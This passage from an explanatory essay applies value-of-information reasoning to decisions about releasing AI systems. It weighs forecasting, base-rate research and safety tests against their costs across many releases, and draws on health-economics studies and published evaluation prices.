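They argue that a good track record on everyday questions doesn't make the forecasts reliable, because errors about rare events barely affect the score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

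In the running example, if the true probability of danger is 0.2%, a forecaster with the undetectable habit of never going below 1% would still never give the chooser a reason to release. She could lose 0.8 per system by relying on that forecaster. The stakes put her threshold at a probability where she can't use a track record to decide whom to believe.

Their argument is weaker against base rates than against forecasts of extinction, which cannot be checked against many cases. Developers release many systems, and the danger of some can come to light within months. If thorough audits of 33 randomly chosen systems found them all safe, the result would favour the low camp by a factor of slightly more than 5, which is what the chooser needs before she will release. Auditing that many systems is feasible, but the audits would have to be accurate, and auditing games so far suggest that this is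 hard to achieve.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, and no calculation of expected loss can answer that objection. They argue that a government should be able to justify a restriction to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't do that. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. On their view, a developer could act on a prior of 2.6% that it can't fully explain, but a regulator who blocked a release on the same basis would have to justify the decision to the developer.

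They suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The institute's check on near-term accuracy found forecasts that were too low, but it covered AI progress rather than catastrophe, so it does not refute their suspicion. If they are right, averaging many forecasts won't remove the bias, since most of the forecasters may share it.

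### Whether the research is worth funding

In 2026 the debate shifted from the forecasts themselves to their funding. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argues that the field began with a tool and then looked for problems to solve. Charities can point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria, but the author sees hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Forecasting is also fun, which may make it feel more useful than it is.

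This is close to the value-of-information test, under which a defender of the funding should be able to name choices that the funding changed.

Rosenberg replies that most of those choices are confidential. He writes that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at government agencies. His clearest public example concerns AI benchmarks. The tournament's forecasters had predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon be too easy, and that progress on them wouldn't resolve disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told the institute that these predictions played a role in its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The forecasting project thus affected a funder's spending on testing, although nobody has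 shown how much better the new benchmarks are.

One participant in the discussion objected that informing a policy is not evidence of improving it. Another thought the companies' scaling policies were poor and would probably have been the same without the institute. Rosenberg concedes that impact is hard to establish publicly and that he is unsure whether the research will have enough. He also discloses his obvious interest in the outcome.

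A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice to organisations, partly agreed with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* in the comments. He thought that forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to helping institutions with particular decisions. Rosenberg similarly finds that decision-makers get most use from conditional forecasts about policies, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These forecasts start from a choice, so it is easier to tell beforehand whether an answer could change that choice.

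The less the research costs, the less it has to achieve to be worthwhile, and its cost may soon fall. Rosenberg expects AI could soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and points out that an AI system won't get bored of producing the huge number of conditional forecasts needed to find informative questions. The forecasts would still have to be accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the platform's best human forecasters were still ahead of every individual AI forecaster in May 2026, though the AI systems were improving.

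## Dividing a budget across many systems

For a single release, a test with 10% error rates (worth 0.619 in the running example) makes a settled base rate unnecessary. But the chooser has to pay for the test again for each new system, while she can reuse a settled base rate, or a check on a test's accuracy, for every comparable system until it goes out of date. With enough systems, settling the base rate can therefore become the better use of the budget.

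### How health economists scale up

Health economists face this all the time, because a study that improves the treatment of one patient improves it for everyone with the same condition. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* gives the usual formula:

population value = value per patient × patients per year × years

The number of years is called the time horizon. Most analysts also discount later years by multiplying the value t years from now by 1/(1 + d)ᵗ, where d is the discount rate. They then subtract the cost of the study.

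*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 designs for a randomised trial of an online programme to help people keep weight off after losing it. A small study had left the programme's effect uncertain. The best design would follow 2,000 people from all of England's weight-loss services for two years and cost £2.57 million. Its results would be worth £20.47 for each person the decision affects. About 89,742 people finish one of these services each year, and discounting at 3.5% a year makes ten years equivalent to about 8.6. The trial is therefore worth £15.8 million, or £13.2 million after its cost.

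The same trial among people who had finished a diabetes remission programme would cost just as much, and its value per person would be almost as high, at £20.15. But only 960 people a year finish that programme, so the trial would lose £2.4 million. Breeze and colleagues estimate that a trial needs about 15,000 people a year to justify its cost.

Information can be valuable even when it informs few decisions, if each one matters a lot. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* (Lindenberg, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) studied a surgical aid relevant to about 250 Dutch patients a year with recurrent cancer. Perfect information was worth almost €3.7 million over ten years, or roughly €1,800 per patient. Decisions about releasing AI systems are more like this case than like weight loss, because they are few and the stakes are high.

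### The break-even number of systems

Suppose the 10% test costs 0.3 per system, and a project to settle the base rate has a one-time cost of 2. If the chooser tests every system, she nets 0.319 per system.

If she settles the base rate first, her next step depends on the answer. At a price of 0.3, the test is worth running only for priors between about 0.45% and 5.6%. If the low camp is right, 0.2% is below that range, so she releases every system untested and gains 0.800 each compared with withholding. If the high camp is right, 5% is inside the range, so she tests every system and nets 0.060 each. The average is 0.430, and with N systems to share the cost of the project, her net value per system is

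0.430 − 2/N

This is higher than 0.319 from the 19th system onwards.

Before costs, this strategy is worth 0.580 per system, less than the 0.619 she would get by testing everything, because she now releases a few dangerous systems that a test would have caught. It is still better after costs, because half the time she doesn't pay for any tests.

That calculation assumes the project always gives the right answer. Suppose it is right only 90% of the time. Her prior is then 0.68% if it favours the low camp and 4.52% if it favours the high camp. The test is worth its price at either prior, so she tests every system anyway and the project adds nothing, however many systems there are. The project is useful only if it is right more than about 95% of the time. At 97%, it would pay for itself if there were at least 43 systems.

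If the test costs 0.7, it isn't worth running at any of these priors. The project is then worth 0.400 per system, so it is worth its cost with 6 or more systems, or with 13 or more if it is right 90% of the time. The table shows how strongly the break-even number depends on the cost of a test.

| Price of a test | Gain per system from settling the base rate | Project pays from | Same, if it is right 90% of the time |
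|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 186th system | never |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 33rd | never |
| 0.3 | 0.111 | 19th | never |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 8th | 46th |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 6th | 13th |

Someone who tests every system also gets some evidence about the base rate. The test would flag about 10% of systems if the low camp is right and 14% if the high camp is, but in a hundred tests, chance alone could easily produce that difference. She would need several hundred tests to be confident which camp is right.

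The break-even numbers also assume that she can use the money she saves on tests for something else, which a team with a fixed evaluation budget may not be able to do. Suppose the budget is 5, which is enough either for 16 tests or for settling the base rate and running 10 tests. With 16 systems to decide on, the tests alone are worth 9.9 and the combination is worth 8.6. With 50 systems, the tests alone are still worth 9.9 because the budget covers only 16 tests, but the combination is worth 22.2 because, if the low camp is right, she can release all 50 without testing most of them. The combination is worth more from 20 systems onwards.

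### Reusing a checked test

Checking a test's accuracy also becomes worthwhile over many systems. Suppose the test costs 0.3, and its miss rate is either 10% or 50% with equal probability. Unchecked, it is worth only 0.104, so she won't run it. Learning the miss rate would let her run the test only if the rate is 10%, which would be worth 0.160 per system on average. A check that cost 2 and settled the question would cover its cost by the 13th system. If she instead ran the test on ten models known to be dangerous, at 0.3 each, the check would cost 3, be worth 0.129 per system and cover its cost by the 24th. This excludes the cost of making the ten models.

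She should consider settling the base rate before she runs this check, though. Without a usable test, settling the base rate is worth 0.400 per system and becomes worthwhile at 6 systems. Once she has settled it, she would use the test only if the high camp turned out to be right, so the check is worth only 0.015 per system and becomes worthwhile at 134 systems.

Expert judgement can be reused too. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) compares two ways of evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In one, people review every run. In the other, experts write down once what to test and how to judge it, software does the testing, and people review only the cases it flags. Dividing the cost of the experts' work by the saving on each run gives the number of runs at which the second method becomes cheaper. For example, using invented prices, suppose the experts cost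 20,000 dollars, a human review costs 500, an automated run costs 20, and people still review a tenth of the runs. The saving is then 430 dollars a run, and the second method is cheaper from the 47th run. The formula compares only costs, so it can favour the second method even if that method misses more dangerous systems.

### How long an answer lasts

A ten-year time horizon is often arbitrary. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) argue in *The Half-Life of Truth* that analysts use it as a stand-in for future changes in technologies, prices and evidence. When the paper modelled those changes explicitly, the value of information about the whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of answering the questions that current research could settle tended to decline.

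Information about a medicine can lose its value slowly. *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* follows 455 drugs and estimates that the average drug stays in use for 57 years. Under certain assumptions, information about a drug is worth 21 times as much in total as it is in a single year.

Evidence about AI systems seems to go out of date much faster. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench when the researchers ran it with different software, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand. They declared the benchmark solved, which makes it of little use for comparing later systems. They have also paused adding new models to the leaderboard.

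The chance of going out of date can go into the formula. If n systems arrive each year, an answer gains v per system, it survives each year with probability s, and the project costs K, the net value over T years is

n · v · Σ (s/(1 + d))ᵗ − K, with t running from 0 to T − 1

This calculation uses the gain of 0.111 and the cost of 2 from the running example, over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%. If the answer never went out of date, the project would recover its cost with just over two systems a year. If the answer had a 30% chance of going out of date each year, the ten years would be equivalent to only 3.0, and the project would need about six systems a year. Discounting has much less effect. In the 30% case, a developer with four comparable releases a year wouldn't recover the cost, but a regulator who ruled on the releases of several developers might.

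### What evaluations cost

Most of the published prices are for computing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly 800 dollars in fees to the model's provider. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than 2,200 dollars with the most expensive of three models. A development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

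*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind the Princeton site, describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about 40,000 dollars, or a little under two dollars a run. Costs vary widely around that average. A single pass of a leading model through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost 2,829 dollars, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article also describes a comparison of agent configurations that cost 22,000 dollars, in which the cost of the same tasks varied by a factor of 33.

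None of these benchmarks measures danger directly, but a test of dangerous capabilities that runs an agent through many tasks has similar computing costs. It also needs people for human baselines (people attempting the same tasks for comparison) and uplift trials (experiments on how much AI help improves people's performance at a dangerous task). The cost of these is mostly labour, and a planner has to get quotes or guess. Some of the table's figures are guesses that assume a rate of 100 dollars an hour.

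| Item | Cost in dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight benchmarks | about 800 | published median |
| One pass of a leading model through GAIA | up to 2,829 or more | published |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | about 40,000 | published |
| Audit of five models, 160 hours | 16,000 | published hours, guessed rate |
| Eight-week forecasting project, about 1,200 hours | 120,000 | rough total from published median hours, guessed rate |

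The two guesses leave out staff, software and the work of preparing the models or questions, which may well cost more than the hours. Breeze and colleagues found that overheads dominated the cost of their trials. Raising the number of participants in a one-year trial from 500 to 2,000 increased its estimated cost only from £1.54 million to £2.01 million. Overheads may also dominate the cost of an uplift trial, though such a trial would usually be much smaller and shorter.

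Institute budgets are a poor guide to the price of one evaluation because they also cover research, staff and policy work. The critic's total for effective altruist donors' spending on forecasting is an estimate.

For a developer who would lose 10 million dollars by withholding a safe system, a test price of 0.3 is 3 million dollars. The computing for a test would come to far less than 0.01, and if that were the whole price, she would test every system and have no use for a settled base rate. Delay probably adds more to the price. A test that holds up release for five weeks uses up nearly a tenth of the benefit of a system with a commercial life of one year. The developer's choice between testing and base-rate research may therefore depend more on how long the tests take than on what the evaluators charge.

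By the same conversion, the forecasting project looks cheap, at about 0.012 for participants' time. Even if the true cost were a hundred times that, it would be less than the 2 in the running example. But the project added little, because it left the two groups nearly as far apart as before.

### A ceiling and a designed study

The value of perfect information is the most any study could be worth, and a particular study may be worth much less. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this distinction to companies deciding whether to pay for trials of AI tools. The paper comes with software called PilotGate and uses invented figures to show how its rules work.

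In one example, a company doesn't know what share of unsafe actions a safety control would stop. Its best estimate is 70%, and it stands to gain $1.5 million if it expands the system. Perfect information about the control would be worth $1,139,964. An experiment with 59 deliberately unsafe attempts would be worth $364,648, about a third as much. A manager who mistook the value of perfect information for the value of the experiment might pay $1 million for the experiment and lose about $635,000 on average.

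A study is sometimes worth almost as much as perfect information. For a live trial of a tool that recommends refunds to staff, perfect information is worth $157,211 and the trial is worth $151,051. Because the gap varies between studies, there is no standard discount to apply to the value of perfect information, and each study's value has to be calculated from its specific design.

The ceiling can still rule out some tests. A live trial of an agent that pays refunds by itself would cost 200,000 dollars, but perfect information about that decision is worth only 88,629, so no trial at that price could be worthwhile. Srivastava instead recommends a 15,000-dollar "shadow run", in which the agent handles real cases without carrying out its decisions. The run wouldn't help the company estimate the agent's savings, but it would reveal the agent's errors, and its purpose is to show whether the agent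 is safe enough for a later trial. Srivastava doesn't calculate what that is worth, so the recommendation rests on judgement.

### The procedure

The steps below put the pieces together for someone with a budget and a queue of systems.

1. Write down the options, the loss from each kind of mistake and the danger threshold that follows. Include options such as releasing with safeguards, because they change what information is worth.
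2. Estimate how many comparable systems will need a decision, when they will arrive, and how long an answer about them is likely to hold.
3. List the rival base rates with their weights, and each available test with its error rates and its price, including delay.
4. Calculate the value of perfect information for each question and multiply it by the number of systems. Drop any project that costs more than its ceiling, but first check whether it would be worth more in combination with another.
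5. For each project that is left, describe a specific study, estimate how often it would give the wrong answer and calculate what it is worth. Do the same for combinations of projects, since their separate values don't add.
6. Subtract the costs and pick the combination with the highest total that fits the budget. Doing nothing is one of the candidates.
7. Before any results come in, write down what each possible result will lead to and who will carry it out.
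8. Change the inputs one at a time, over the range that informed people would accept, and see which of them change the answer. Spend more effort on those inputs before committing the money.
9. Set a date, or an event such as a new generation of models, for doing the calculation again.

*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a shortcut for deciding whether to gather more evidence. In its example, a company has to assign language models to different kinds of work on a fixed budget. The company first finds the best assignment using its best estimates of quality. It then solves the problem again after lowering the estimates for every model it picked and raising them for every alternative, as far as the evidence allows. If the original assignment is still the best, the company can stop measuring. If not, it should measure only the models and tasks on which the two solutions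 differ.

For the release decision, the shortcut is to try the highest and lowest base rates that anyone credible defends, and stop if both lead to the same choice. Khosravi and Huo could rarely stop there, since with the measurement error they found in real data, the evidence settled the assignment in only 1 of 210 cases. They also show that repeated scoring doesn't correct a biased scorer, so a company can spend its whole budget and remain just as uncertain about quality.

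### How the calculation goes wrong

The base rate can change between generations of models. Suppose the chooser learned that the rate was 0.2% and has been releasing systems untested, and then it rises to 5%. Each release now has an expected loss of 4.950, compared with 0.890 if she had kept testing. The difference on one release cancels what she saved by not testing 18 earlier systems.

This failure is hard to notice because she stopped testing when she learned that the base rate was low. Testing one system in ten would reveal the change too slowly, because the share of flagged systems differs so little between the camps. Occasional thorough audits of randomly chosen systems would be better evidence. So would discovering that a dangerous system had been released, which is 25 times as probable for any one system at a base rate of 5% as at 0.2%. Srivastava's rules are stricter and apply even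 without a sign of change. Under them, tests of safety controls don't count after 180 days, and evidence about a system that only recommends actions never counts for one that takes them.

Results may arrive too late. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* points out that a longer follow-up leaves fewer patients who can benefit from a trial. In the running example, if the chooser has to decide on ten systems before the project reports, the project needs 29 systems instead of 19 to be worth its cost. A test of a single system can also come too late. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that anyone can use to run it, a test result the following week can't undo the release. The chooser can easily check for this problem by comparing the planned date of the report with the dates of the decisions it should inform.

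Sometimes nobody is bound to act on a test's result. Suppose the chooser's organisation would withhold the system without a test, and after a test it follows the result only some of the time and otherwise still withholds. At a price of 0.3, the 10% test is then worth buying only if the organisation follows the result at least 48% of the time. Competition makes this worse for developers. Bova and colleagues warn that it can prevent the people in charge from acting on a good estimate of danger.

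PilotGate includes such a case, a trial of an agent that pays refunds after staff approve them. The trial would cost $140,000, and its results appear to be worth $335,104, the highest figure on the list. But the company's risk rules would forbid the expansion whatever the trial found, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the proposal before anyone reconsiders paying for a trial. Asking what would happen after the best and worst possible results is enough to spot the problem.

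People also treat the value of perfect information, which is a ceiling, as the value of a real study. Williams, Ker and colleagues (2022), in *A cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis to inform future research*, looked at whether older people with mild head injuries should get a drug that reduces bleeding. They valued perfect information at £22.4 million for the United Kingdom over 20 years and concluded that this supported a planned trial. They acknowledge that they didn't calculate the value of the trial itself. The trial may well be worth its cost, since the ceiling is high and most of it comes from things the trial would measure.

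The same reasoning can fail badly in the running example. Going by the ceiling, base-rate research is worth its cost from the 19th system onward, but a project that is right 90% of the time is never worth its cost. Proposals that make this mistake typically put a value on "resolving" a question without giving a sample size or estimating how often the study would be wrong.

Finally, the answer can depend on a single input. Williams and colleagues took the drug's effect on deaths from an earlier trial in more seriously affected patients. When they assumed a much smaller effect, with the same uncertainty around it, the value of perfect information rose from £22.4 million to £71.7 million. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, the maximum value of another trial is between £37 million and £170 million, but falls to between £8 million and £36 million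 if the time horizon is cut to two years.

The release decision may be most sensitive to the stakes. If the chooser thought a dangerous release was 300 times as bad as withholding a safe system, rather than 99 times, the project would become worthwhile at the 8th system instead of the 19th, and she would use the tests differently. At 99, she releases without testing if the low camp is right and tests if the high camp is right. At 300, she tests if the low camp is right and withholds every system if the high camp is right, because even a system that passed would be too risky to release.
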